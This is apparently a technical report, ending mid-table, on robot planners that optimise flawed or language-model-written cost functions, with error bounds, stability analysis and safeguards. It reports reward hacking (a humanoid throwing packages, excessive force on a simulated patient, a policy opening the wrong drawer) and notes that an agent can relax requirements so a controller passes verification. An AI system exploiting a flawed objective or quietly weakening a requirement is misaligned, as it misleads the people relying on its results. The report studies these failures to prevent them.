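A robot can behave badly because the cost function is wrong, because the simulator is wrong, or because the search never tried a better plan. For example, when a physical arm misses the block it was meant to push, the cost function may be right and the simulator wrong. More search helps only if the search missed a better plan. If the cost function or the simulator is wrong, a more thorough search is more likely to find plans that score well because of the error.

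### Telling the causes apart

One world model in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) predicted that a cube would attach to the robot's arm even when the gripper had missed it. A planner that relies on this prediction gains little from grasping properly, and better search cannot fix the prediction. The researchers instead recorded the failures, trained the world model on them and retrained the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83% to 89% with this world model, and from 67% to 85% with another.

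Planning further ahead can also make a model's errors worse. *HaM-World* (2026) extended a planner's horizon from 6 steps to 20 and changed nothing else. Return fell by 9% to 86% on three of four tasks, because prediction errors accumulate along the plan.

The cause of a failure is sometimes unclear. In one scene in *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a planner that updated its plan four times predicted a cost of 19.7, and the task succeeded. With eight or twelve updates, the predicted cost fell to 10.3, and the task failed. Too little search can't explain the failure, but the paper doesn't establish whether the model, the cost, the short horizon or a later decision caused it.

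A failure can also have two causes acting together. In *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026), an off-road robot controlled by MPPI began to cut inside its target path, and after about two seconds a person had to stop it from driving into dense vegetation. The robot had moved as its model predicted, so the model did not cause the failure. The paper attributes it to a low weight on staying near the path, combined with too few samples close to the path.

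One way to find out why the planner chose the wrong plan is to score the plan that the person wanted in the planner's simulator. If its cost is lower than the chosen plan's, the search failed to find it. If its cost is higher, the cost function or the simulator is wrong, and comparing the predicted movement with the robot's actual movement shows whether the simulator is at fault.

A robot's bad choice alone does not show whether its reward or its world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and a model exploitable if it causes such a reversal with the reward unchanged. The paper proves that for every reversal caused by a wrong model, some wrong reward would cause the same reversal in the real world. It also restates an earlier theorem that, when the robot can vary its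 policy continuously, any reward that distinguishes between policies either ranks them exactly as the true reward does or reverses at least one pair. Nearly every approximate reward therefore reverses some pair, and the practical question is whether the optimizer will reach that reversal.

### A bound on the damage

Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of a plan $u$, and $\hat D(u)$ the cost that the planner computes for it. Suppose the two differ by at most $e$ on every candidate plan. The planner picks $\hat u$, the plan with the lowest computed cost, although the best plan is really $u^*$. Then

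$$D(\hat u) \;\le\; \hat D(\hat u) + e \;\le\; \hat D(u^*) + e \;\le\; D(u^*) + 2e$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no candidate has a lower computed cost than $\hat u$. So the chosen plan is at most $2e$ worse than the best one, and it can be exactly that much worse. If $e$ is 2, a plan with a true cost of 10 and another with a true cost of 14 can both have a computed cost of 12, and the optimizer may choose the second.

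*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this theorem for planners whose learned model mispredicts the future. The proof uses only two numbers for each plan, so it also holds when the cost function is wrong.

If the search stops early, with a plan whose computed cost is $g$ above the lowest, the bound becomes $2e + g$. More search reduces $g$, but it can only raise $e$ or leave it unchanged, because $e$ is the largest error among the candidates considered.

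In this invented example, a humanoid has to push a package to a target, and two cost functions score the same five plans.

| Plan | True cost | Cost function A | Cost function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the package straight | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Push it along a slight curve | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Push it too fast | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Stand still | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Throw it | 40 | 42 | 8 |

Function A is wrong by 2 on every plan. With it, the planner picks the slight curve, which is only 1 worse than the best plan. Function B is right on four plans but wrong by 32 on the fifth, throwing the package, so the planner picks that plan, which is 30 worse than the best.

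An engineer who tested both functions on ordinary behaviour (pushing and standing) would find no error in B and an average error of 2 in A, and would choose B. A planner that sampled only a few plans close to pushing would also do well with B, but a wider search would find the throw.

The direction of the error matters too. If B had overpriced the throw by 32, giving it a cost of 72, the planner would have pushed the package straight. You and colleagues call a bad plan with a low computed cost a hole, and write that only underestimates affect the result. Their own inequality is a little less favourable:

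$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \;\le\; \big[\hat D(u^*) - D(u^*)\big] + \text{depth of the deepest hole}$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which the planner overestimates the cost of the best plan, so overestimates can also do harm. But the same argument works with any other good plan in place of $u^*$, so the loss stays small if the planner gets the cost of at least one good plan roughly right and doesn't greatly underestimate the cost of any plan. Underestimating the cost of a single bad plan can be enough to cause harm.

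You et al. also prove that the average error on ordinary data can be zero while the error on the planner's own candidates is arbitrarily large. In their experiments, the usual validation error did not explain a 14-point spread in success between training runs. They suggest collecting data where the holes are, or adding a penalty for plans that lead far from the data.

In practice nobody can measure $e$, since that would require knowing the true cost of every candidate plan. A large $e$ also doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If a cost function is 50 too high on every plan, its error is 50, but the optimizer still chooses the right plan.

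### Planning with rewards learned from people

In *Goodhart in the Planner* (November 2026), Bakshi and Bose measured how much an MPPI planner loses by searching hard under an imperfect reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

Their rewards were neural networks trained on comparisons. A person, or a program that imitates one, compares two short clips of a robot and picks the better clip. Training then adjusts the network to give that clip the higher score. The five main tasks were all simulated: making a two-legged robot run, making a one-legged robot hop, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and opening a window.

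Crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons for each of the two walking robots and agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the runner and 64% for the hopper. For the arm tasks, a program generated up to 2,000 comparisons, which agreed with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also compared several hundred pairs of drawer and plate clips themselves, without knowing the true scores. They agreed with the true ranking on about 97% of the pairs they could decide.

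The planner started from a cloned policy, a network that imitates the recorded behaviour. At each step it added noise to the policy's plan to get 256 candidates, simulated each for 20 steps and averaged them with MPPI weights. A temperature of 3 gave a gentle search, and a temperature of 0.01 gave a hard one that put nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plans. The planner used the true simulator, so its dynamics model had no error. The table shows the true return, where higher is better.

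| Method | Runner | Hopper | Drawer, program's labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
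| Learned reward, calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

(The program's labels here are 500 comparisons, and the human labels are 300.)

Hard search more than doubled the runner's return with the true reward, but with the learned reward it did worse than the cloned policy on every task in the table. The worst case was the drawer with human labels, where hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time. The learned reward explains only part of the hopper's poor result, since hard search made the hopper fall even with the true reward. A 20-step plan is too short to include the fall.

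The window was an exception. Hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels.

### How far the planner moves

Bakshi and Bose measured how far the planner's weights were from equal weights. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over $k$ of the 256 plans, their distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\ln(256/k)}$$

which is 0 for all 256 plans and about 2.4 for a single plan. Within each task, the change in true return stayed close to a curve of the form $a\,d - b\,d^2$. The runner and the hopper gained at first and then lost, with peaks near distances of 1.2 and 1.0. These distances correspond to an even spread over roughly 60 and 94 plans. The drawer and the plate lost from the start, and the window gained throughout.

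For the drawer, the curve's initial slope became positive at around 1,200 labeled comparisons, and hard search was safe with 2,000. For the plate, hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 comparisons.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a learned reward, did not reveal the problem. The drawer reward trained on 500 comparisons picked the better clip in 88% of held-out pairs, yet its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The reward trained on human labels had the highest test accuracy, 97%, and led to the worst planning. Control experiments suggested that the cause was the absence of the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person could not decide. The drawer opened in six of ten runs when the reward was trained on all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when it was trained on only the decided pairs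 in their true order. The planner has to choose between plans that look alike, and the labels lacked those comparisons.

In recorded runs with the program's labels, the arm moved to a corner that the data had never covered and stayed there, because the learned reward was high there. With human labels, the arm made the pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

Instead of the largest error, Bakshi and Bose use $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the error across the candidates, which ignores any error shared by all of them. They prove that

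$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma s, \qquad s = \sqrt{256/k - 1}$$

where $s$ has this form when the weight is even over $k$ plans. As an invented example, let the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let $\sigma$ be 0.2. The best 64 plans score about 1.27 above average, and $s$ is 1.73, so the true gain is at least 0.92. The single best plan scores about 2.8 above average, but $s$ is 16, so the true result could be 0.4 worse than not searching at all. That is the worst case, in which the error favours exactly the plan that the planner picks.

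### Which remedies helped

The calibrated search in the table builds on this bound. Someone ranks the two plans in each of 100 pairs drawn from the planner's own candidates. The share of pairs that the learned reward orders the same way gives an estimate of the reward's error, which sets how hard the planner searches. If the reward does no better than chance, the planner stops searching and gives every plan the same weight.

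The robot opened the drawer and moved the plate in every run with this rule. Bakshi and Bose call it the safest fix they tested, but on those tasks it is safe mainly because it searches so little. It scored no higher on them than equal weights and lower than the cloned policy alone, so an engineer with such a reward would have done better to use the cloned policy without planning.

The rule also needs an independent ranking. The main results used the true ranking, which a real robot would not have. The drawer opened in only five of ten runs when the person whose labels had trained the reward also ranked the 100 pairs, but in all ten when the other researcher ranked them.

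Training five reward networks and penalizing disagreement between them raised the drawer's return under hard search from 504 to 801, but did not help on the plate. Networks trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, so their outputs can match and still be wrong. Collecting labels on the planner's own runs helped most. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from those runs, hard search scored 834, and 975 with the disagreement penalty, which is more than the cloned policy.

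The losses also appeared when a learned model replaced the simulator, and when the reward was computed from camera images. But most settings had only ten runs, and all the learned rewards were small networks.

### From learned rewards to written ones

No language model wrote these rewards, so the percentages do not apply to systems such as CoRAL. A neural network can give almost any score to a situation unlike its training data, such as the empty corner. A formula for the squared distance between palm and handle gives sensible values everywhere, and a person can read it, so arbitrary scores like these are probably rarer in written cost functions.

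But omissions also create errors that an optimizer can exploit. A cost function with no term for impact assigns too low a cost to every plan with a hard impact, and a harder search will find such a plan if it lowers the cost from other terms. The $2e$ bound applies to any score, whatever its origin. The advice to test a cost function on the planner's own plans should also apply.

Planners with written costs have one disadvantage compared with Bakshi and Bose's planner, which sampled around a policy that could already open the drawer. Many of the planners described earlier sample around their own previous plan, and if that plan is bad, a gentler search doesn't restore competent behaviour.

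CoRAL's temperature rule spreads the weight over about a fifth of the rollouts, which keeps $d$ at or below about 1.3 whether or not the cost function is right. The runner's return peaked near that value, but 1.3 would already have been too far for the drawer and the plate.

### Measurements on rewards that language models wrote

The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a common test bench for methods such as Eureka. Language models write the rewards without seeing the benchmark's own hand-written reward, which is then used to score the trained policies. Two of the researchers also watched videos and rated whether each robot had done the task and whether it had moved as they expected.

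On walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies reached more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Li and colleagues describe this in their survey as a measurement of reward hacking, which is fair, but the policies exploited the hand-written reward. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, scored about as well. A high score therefore does not rule out a bizarre gait. But 70 of the 73 humanoid ratings were at the bottom of the scale for naturalness, so the study does not show that a higher score made the gait worse.

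In a more worrying case, a simulated care robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Video does not show force, which may be why the raters' judgments of success correlated only 0.36 with the benchmark score on the care tasks, compared with 0.78 on simple tabletop tasks.

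*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards written by GPT-5, a 2025 model, with the full instruction. In one task, the instruction told a humanoid to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The success test checked only where the package ended up, and Eureka's search produced a humanoid that threw or kicked the package.

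Lee and colleagues added a step in which GPT-5 uses visual feedback on the trained robot's movements to revise the reward. Early in this search, the humanoid succeeded every time, but it leaned on the package with its torso and scored 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. GPT-5 then made the reward for moving the package depend on contact with both hands, and the score eventually rose to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, the average score was 0.70 with visual feedback and 0.47 with Eureka, though Eureka's success rate was slightly higher. GPT-4.1 assigned these scores from videos, so it could have missed forces that aren't visible, as the BIRD raters did.

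### Five kinds of error

Some mistakes in generated code are easy to notice because they usually crash the program before the robot moves. *Text2Reward* (2023) examined faulty reward programs and found syntax errors, mismatched array sizes and references to nonexistent variables. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) found the fewest crashes with Language to Rewards, where the model only fills in numbers for existing functions. The errors in the next table are harder to detect because the program runs normally.

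| Error | What the robot does | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted term | Reaches the goal in an unwanted way, or does not start | A total cost that falls as expected, or one that is the same for nearly every rollout |
| Wrong scale | Pursues one aim and neglects the others | One term that makes up almost the whole total |
| False premise about the scene | Acts sensibly for a different situation | A description that contradicts the sensor readings |
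| Wrong sign or unit | Moves away from the goal, or far past it | A total cost that falls while the real error grows |
| Outdated cost function | Continues with a finished or cancelled task | A change in the scene since the last update of the cost function |

An omitted term is the hardest error to find in a log, because the log records only the terms that are in the cost function. When the omission results in a thrown package, an observer would notice at once. An observer would probably not notice the force on the patient's arm, so finding that error would take a separate force measurement. When the drawer handle was left out, the hand stayed still because moving it would not have lowered the cost.

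A log of each cost term multiplied by its weight reveals terms with the wrong scale. CoRAL's weights of 1,000 to 1 would stand out immediately. The off-road robot's problem would be less obvious, because the log would show its distance from the path growing while the total cost stayed low.

A formula based on a false premise can still look reasonable. In the ramp merge, for example, the car collided after a description had ruled out any risk. The log has to include the description as well as the weights so that people can compare the description with what the sensors measured.

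Li and colleagues cite a reward from the system RoboGen that was meant to encourage folding a chair but had the wrong sign, so it encouraged unfolding it. As an example of a wrong unit, suppose GPT-4 had left out the conversion to radians for the robot dog that stands upright, and had set the pitch target to 90 instead of 1.571. With a weight of 0.6, tipping one radian past vertical would lower the total cost by about 105, while the height error of a torso flat on the floor would add only 0.42. The robot would therefore tip over backwards, unless the software converts such angles to their equivalents within one turn.

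An outdated cost function may have been correct when the language model wrote it. The planner of Lu and colleagues kept holding an eraser because the final stage still included the term for holding it. In the log, the cost for that term would stay small and steady while the task made no further progress.

Research on logistics and scheduling, where language models also write objectives for optimizers, suggests that one good result is weak evidence that a program is correct. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 6,292 optimization programs written by language models. Among programs that found the correct optimal value, up to 31.1% contained a structural error, depending on the model. For instance, a program can leave out a rule that doesn't affect the answer for the numbers in the test.

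*OptiLoop* (2026) lists checks that robot engineers could adapt. One is to look for costs that appear in the data but not in the code. Another is to change a price and see whether the plan changes, which exposes cost terms that cannot affect any decision. To adapt the second check, an engineer could multiply each weight by ten in simulation and see whether the robot's movement changes. The step count in CoRAL's cutting-board function would fail this test.

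### Exposure at run time and in training

A planner usually acts on a new cost function before anyone has seen the function's effects, but it can drop the function just as fast. The delay comes from noticing the problem and waiting for the language model to write a replacement. With the off-road robot, about two seconds passed between the first bad plan and the intervention, even though a person was already watching.

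People can test a trained policy before using it, but any fault they miss will be in every robot that runs the policy until somebody retrains it. Training also searches much more than a single planning step does. Lee and colleagues trained each humanoid policy for 10 million simulated steps, whereas a planning step with 256 rollouts of 20 steps simulates about 5,000. A hard-to-discover behaviour that the cost function penalizes too little, such as throwing a package, is therefore probably more likely to appear in training than in planning.

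Suppose, for illustration, that one cost function in 200 has a dangerous fault. A robot that receives 40 new cost functions a day gets a faulty one every five days on average, and the fault lasts until someone replaces the function. A policy trained on one reward function has a 0.5% chance of being faulty, or 0.05% if tests catch nine faults in ten. But if a fault gets through, the robot may repeat it for months.

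Tests in simulation can miss faults in a reward. Li and colleagues report that a four-legged robot trained with a reward that the Eureka method had found in simulation did not walk at all on real hardware. The prompt for that reward had no safety instruction, and the simulated physics was not varied. The later system DrEureka wrote a reward from a prompt that included a safety instruction, and the robot walked at 1.21 metres per second even without varied physics.

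A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to open the middle drawer, using a learned reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Two standard checks did not detect this problem, because they measured how well the reward model separated successes from failures overall and whether the success rate rose. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts.

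Most failures in that task achieved little and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring failures with both successes and attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues check before training whether a known bad outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. If it does, they predict that training will make it more common. This prediction held in all nine studies in which they tried it. Engineers could apply the same check to a reward program written by a language model, but only for bad outcomes they have thought of.

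Testing in advance works best for omitted terms, wrong scales, and wrong signs or units, because these errors are in the program from the start. Whether a cost function rests on a false premise or is outdated depends on the robot's surroundings at that moment. A planner that accepts new cost functions while it runs can have either problem even if every function passed its tests, so something has to keep comparing the cost function with the scene.

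## Limiting what the language model may change

Advance testing cannot catch a false assumption about tomorrow's traffic, so designers also restrict what a language model can change while the robot runs. Some systems let the model set a target height and little else, while others let it write any formula.

### From target values to free code

| What the language model may change | What this allows | What can go wrong | Example |
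|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | A new posture, speed or destination | A wrong number or unit, or targets that conflict | Language to Rewards |
| Weights within ranges | Trade-offs, such as comfort against speed | One aim crowds out another although every weight is in range | The Delft car, LanguageMPC |
| Which terms are active | New combinations for new tasks | A needed term is missing, or a finished one stays on | The library of Lu and colleagues |
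| Constraints and safety margins | Reversing, or passing through a narrower gap | The planner enforces a limit that is too loose, or cannot satisfy one that is too strict | The ETH scale car |
| Free cost code | Conditions, stages and quantities that no engineer foresaw | Any omission, wrong sign or wrong scale that code can contain | Eureka, CoRAL, GeoManip |

Many systems fit more than one row. GPT-4 in Language to Rewards can switch terms off as well as set targets, for example.

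Letting a language model change more is not always more dangerous. In *Hey Robot!*, the model can write a new cost function but cannot change the collision constraints. The model on the ETH car can change only eleven numbers, but one of them is the track's safety margin, which it can set to zero. Locking that margin would do more to prevent crashes than banning free-form code.

Terms that are individually correct can also combine badly. *MPC Builder for Autonomous Drive* (2022), which uses no language model, assembles a controller from prepared parts for pedestrians, parallel vehicles and crossing vehicles while the car drives. In one test, a pedestrian stopped on the road. The car began its turn, stopped safely in front of the pedestrian and then blocked a crossing vehicle.

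*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) proposes a different scale with five levels, from a fixed control law to a system that revises its own goals. It puts any system that reshapes its cost function at the top level. The scale is too coarse here because a model that adjusts the cost to make a ride gentler would rank with one that writes the whole cost function.

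### Agentic MPC

Miyaoka and Inoue give a language-model agent wide authority in *Agentic MPC for Semantic Control System Resynthesis* (2026). The agent interprets messages from people, observations of the surroundings and outside knowledge, and uses them to rebuild the controller's specifications. In their driving example, the car adapts to personal preferences and yields to an emergency vehicle.

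Emergency vehicles are a good argument for letting the language model change hard constraints. Suppose a hard constraint keeps the car behind the stop line at a red light, and an ambulance behind the car can get through only if the car rolls forward. No choice of weights will make the planner cross the line, so the constraint itself has to change.

But an agent that can lift a constraint for an ambulance can also lift it in response to a false message. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, cites demonstrations in which attackers got robots controlled by language models to carry out unsafe physical actions. Engineers could keep much of the benefit by writing an "ambulance" set of constraints beforehand and letting the agent decide only when to use it. A false message could still trigger that set at the wrong time, but the agent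 could not replace it with a worse one.

How long a change lasts also matters. In *ChatMPC* (2023), an earlier system from the same research group, a user's chat messages update specifications that stay in force after the current run. This suits lasting preferences, but it also means that a misunderstood message can affect later runs.

### Does MPC keep the robot safe anyway?

Baumann and colleagues claim that the controller's constraints keep the ETH car safe whatever the language model does. Du and Chan similarly argue that a controller keeps its guarantees when a language model adjusts the controller's parameters, so they rate such systems, including LanguageMPC, as the best trade-off between capability and guarantees.

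Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) are more sceptical in *SanDRA*, where they credit both the ETH car and LanguageMPC with a safety check but classify neither as formally correct. LanguageMPC's results support their scepticism, since it had three collisions even though its cost function included a term for keeping its distance from other vehicles.

The claim holds only for hard constraints, and only under three conditions, each of which can fail: the language model cannot change the constraints, the planner can satisfy them, and the dynamics model and perception they rely on are correct.

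Unlike a hard constraint, a large fixed penalty does not rule out a forbidden plan, as the Delft car's collision showed. Suppose engineers add 1,000 to the cost of any plan that enters a forbidden zone, and a language model then writes a term that subtracts 50 for every step near a target inside the zone. Over a plan of 32 steps, that term can reduce the cost by 1,600, which is more than the penalty, so the planner enters the zone.

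A constraint can also become impossible to satisfy. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) describes a simulated car that is waiting in the middle of an intersection to turn left across oncoming traffic when the light turns red. After 2.1 seconds, no control input satisfies the traffic-light rules, so the planner cannot produce a plan. The software needed 5 seconds of computing, including 2.2 seconds to find which constraints conflicted. A real car would need something else to control it during that time.

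One remedy is to decide beforehand which rules to relax first. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) softens the rules in order of priority, using slacks, which are amounts by which a plan may break a rule for a penalty. The planner can then nearly always find a plan, but the softened rules are no longer hard constraints.

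In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) warn that letting a learning system tune an MPC controller's weights and constraints can put feasibility at risk. Weights can affect feasibility because they influence where the robot goes, even though they do not determine which plans the constraints permit. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and an obstacle comes into view 30 metres ahead. From 15 metres per second, the car stops in 22.5 metres. From 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres, so braking cannot avoid the obstacle. A heavier weight on speed can therefore make a safety constraint impossible to satisfy later, even if the car has satisfied it at every step until then.

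The planner applies its constraints to predicted positions. The pose tracker in CoRAL had an average error of 13.2 millimetres, so a plan that keeps 10 millimetres clear of an object in the simulator could hit the real object.

### The language model as a slow supervisor

Control theorists have a way to analyse a component that is slow and sometimes wrong. Du and Chan treat the language model as a supervisor that sets parameters $\theta$, such as targets, weights or constraints, at separate times $t_k$. A fast controller $\kappa$ computes the action $u$ from the current state $x$ and the latest parameters:

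$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\, \theta(t_k)\big) \quad \text{until the next answer at } t_{k+1}$$

They compare this arrangement to control over an unreliable network. The model's response time acts as a delay, and a failed call acts as a lost packet. Writing numbers as text amounts to rounding them. A plausible but wrong answer acts as a disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

When a call to the language model fails, the controller keeps the last parameters it received. This is sensible if those parameters are cautious. In the ramp merge, keeping the cautious weights for a long time would only have made the car drive slowly, but the weights for a clear path were dangerous as soon as the path was not clear. In Lin and colleagues' system, the car switches to a fail-safe trajectory if the language model does not answer in time. A compromise would be to give each set of parameters an expiry time,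 after which the controller returns to safe defaults.

For wrong answers, the survey writes the parameters as $\theta = \theta^* + \delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal choice and $\delta$ is the language model's error. It assumes a limit on how often large errors occur:

$$P(\lVert \delta \rVert > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

If the controller responds smoothly to its parameters, the error in the action is at most proportional to the error in the parameters:

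$$\lVert \Delta\kappa \rVert \le L_\kappa \lVert \delta \rVert$$

The number $L_\kappa$ is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the controller can magnify a change in $\theta$.

The last ingredient is input-to-state stability, which means that a bounded disturbance can push the system only a bounded distance from its target. For example, suppose a car's sideways distance $x$ from the lane centre follows $\dot x = -2x + d$, where $-2x$ is the controller's correction and $d$ is the disturbance. If $d$ never exceeds 0.1 metres per second in either direction, the car ends up within 0.05 metres of the centre, because at that distance the correction cancels the largest disturbance.

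Du and Chan combine these steps into a stability template. If the controller with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable, and the language model's error is bounded in the sense above, then the whole system is expected to stay within some distance of where it should be. That distance grows with the error and with the time between calls to the model. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and say the assumptions have to be specified for each system.

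The bound on the error is the hardest assumption to justify. Du and Chan call finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field. A language model can be confident and wrong, so its output probabilities do not give its error rate.

Even if the error rate were known to be low, an error larger than the task tolerates would become likely over many calls. If 1% of answers exceed the tolerated error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such answer in 100 calls is 63%.

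The ideal parameters are also unclear. Jain and colleagues found that the best weights for a planner can differ a lot from the weights that describe good driving. Stability also does not guarantee safety, since a bound of half a metre is too loose for a car in a gap with 30 centimetres to spare.

### When a small change flips the plan

The smoothness assumption fails for the kind of planner in this report, because a small change in a weight can give a completely different plan the lowest cost.

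Suppose a car behind a parked lorry can either pass or wait. Passing has a cost of $4w$, where $w$ is the weight on using the oncoming lane, and waiting has a cost of 8. Passing begins with acceleration at 1 m/s², and waiting begins with braking at 3 m/s². At $w = 1.99$ the cost of passing is 7.96, so the car accelerates, but at $w = 2.01$ it is 8.04, so the car brakes. Changing the weight by 0.02 therefore changes the command by 4 m/s². Any smaller change that crosses $w = 2$ has the same effect, so no finite $L_\kappa$ can bound the change in command relative to the change in weight.

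MPPI averages its plans, which restores smoothness but has a drawback. If these two plans are the only samples, the command depends on the temperature $\lambda$ as follows.

| Temperature | Command at $w = 1.99$ | Command at $w = 2.01$ | Largest magnification, $4/\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.96 | −1.04 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −0.61 | −1.39 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | −2.93 | 400 |

At a temperature of 1, the command hardly changes, but the car brakes gently, which is part of neither plan. At 0.01, the car follows one plan or the other, and the abrupt switch between them nearly returns. The stability template therefore works best for errors that shift a plan gradually, such as a slightly wrong target speed, and provides little information about errors that change which plan is chosen.

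### Checks on the answer itself

The easiest safeguard is to inspect the language model's answer before the planner receives it. In *MILD* (2026), a driving assistant, the model must answer in a fixed format with fields for objectives, constraints and high-level actions. Any explicit throttle, brake or steering command makes the answer invalid. The format also has a field for a vehicle limit "that has been verified". This field helps people who read the log later, but the language model writes it, so it does not prove that anything checked the limit.

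Range checks and rescaling catch extreme numbers. With ratings from 1 to 10, the Delft formula keeps the weight on collision risk between about 12 and 400, around a nominal value of 100. But the ratio of that weight to the speed weight can still vary a hundredfold, from 4.5 to 455. Since this ratio determines whether the car waits or goes, engineers should limit important ratios as well as individual weights.

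Some systems send a rejected answer back to the model. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz use an operator agent, a validator and a reprompter to control chemical plants. But retrying creates more chances for a weak validator to accept a bad proposal. If a validator accepts one bad proposal in ten, a model that makes five bad proposals has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted.

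In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025), the language model only translates a request into numerical requirements, including a limit on how strongly the system may amplify disturbances. A conventional procedure then designs a controller to meet them. The prompt defines "fast" as a settling time of 2 to 3 seconds, for instance. If verification finds a violation, a second agent revises the numbers and tries again, and the certificate then covers the revised numbers. If the agent relaxed a requirement to make the design feasible, the controller can pass verification and still be slower or less steady than the person asked for.

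### How fast and how often weights may change

Switching between good controllers can itself make a robot unstable. Eslami and Yu simulate a system with two controllers, each of which brings it to rest when used alone. The system diverges if it switches between them too often.

The explanation uses a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from rest, much as energy does. Under either controller, this number shrinks at a rate of at least 0.609 per second. But the function differs between the two controllers, so a switch can multiply the number by up to 2.2. Recovering from one switch takes up to $\ln 2.2 / 0.609$, or 1.3 seconds, and a system that switches more often than once every 1.3 seconds may never settle. In simulation, the boundary between settling and not settling was close to this interval.

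Gradual parameter changes and delays reduce the margin further. The condition for guaranteed stability is

$$\gamma - L_\theta\,\rho - \beta\,\bar\tau - \frac{\ln \nu}{\tau_a} > 0$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of 0.609, $\rho$ the speed at which parameters change, $\bar\tau$ the total delay, $\nu$ the factor of 2.2 and $\tau_a$ the average time between switches. The constants $L_\theta$ and $\beta$, here 0.8 and 2.5, measure how sensitive the system is to parameter changes and to delay. Eslami and Yu treat the left side as a budget.

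| | Cautious settings | Aggressive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Parameter changes ($\rho$ = 0.15 or 3.5) | −0.120 | −2.800 |
| Delay (0.03 s or 0.20 s) | −0.075 | −0.500 |
| Switching (every 4 s or every 0.4 s) | −0.197 | −1.971 |
| What remains | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The system settled with the cautious settings and diverged with the aggressive ones. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the budget is a reliable early warning of instability. One run of each kind is too little evidence for that, and because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, a system with a negative budget may still be stable.

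The treatment of delay is probably too strict for the robots described here. In this example, a delay of 0.25 seconds would use up the whole margin, and GPT-3.5 took ten times as long in LanguageMPC. But LanguageMPC's planner kept responding to new measurements while it waited for GPT-3.5, so the delay did not slow the feedback that keeps the car steady.

A minimum time between changes prevents rapid switching, as do separate upper and lower thresholds like those in VLS. Kostelac and colleagues mention limiting how far parameters may move in one update. If a weight could fall by at most 20% per update, the Delft weight on collision risk would need ten updates to drop from 100 to its minimum, which would give people time to notice. The same limit would slow a return to caution, so it makes sense to restrict only changes that loosen a safeguard.

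### Trying out a cost function first

A system can also simulate how the robot would behave under each new cost function before the robot uses it. This would improve on the Delft confirmation step, because passengers could watch the predicted drive instead of reading a description.

How much such a test proves depends on which situations it covers. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies this for simulators written by language models. A model writes the simulator as a program from examples of how a system moves, and a test accepts the program if it reproduces $N$ sampled runs. If a rule matters in a share $r$ of such runs, the chance that all $N$ independent runs miss it is

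$$(1 - r)^N$$

One experiment uses a cart on a track, with a small reward to the left and a large one behind a wall to the right. The test runs use random actions, so the cart rarely reaches the wall. When the wall is farther away, the cart reaches it even less often.

| Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Chance that 80 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
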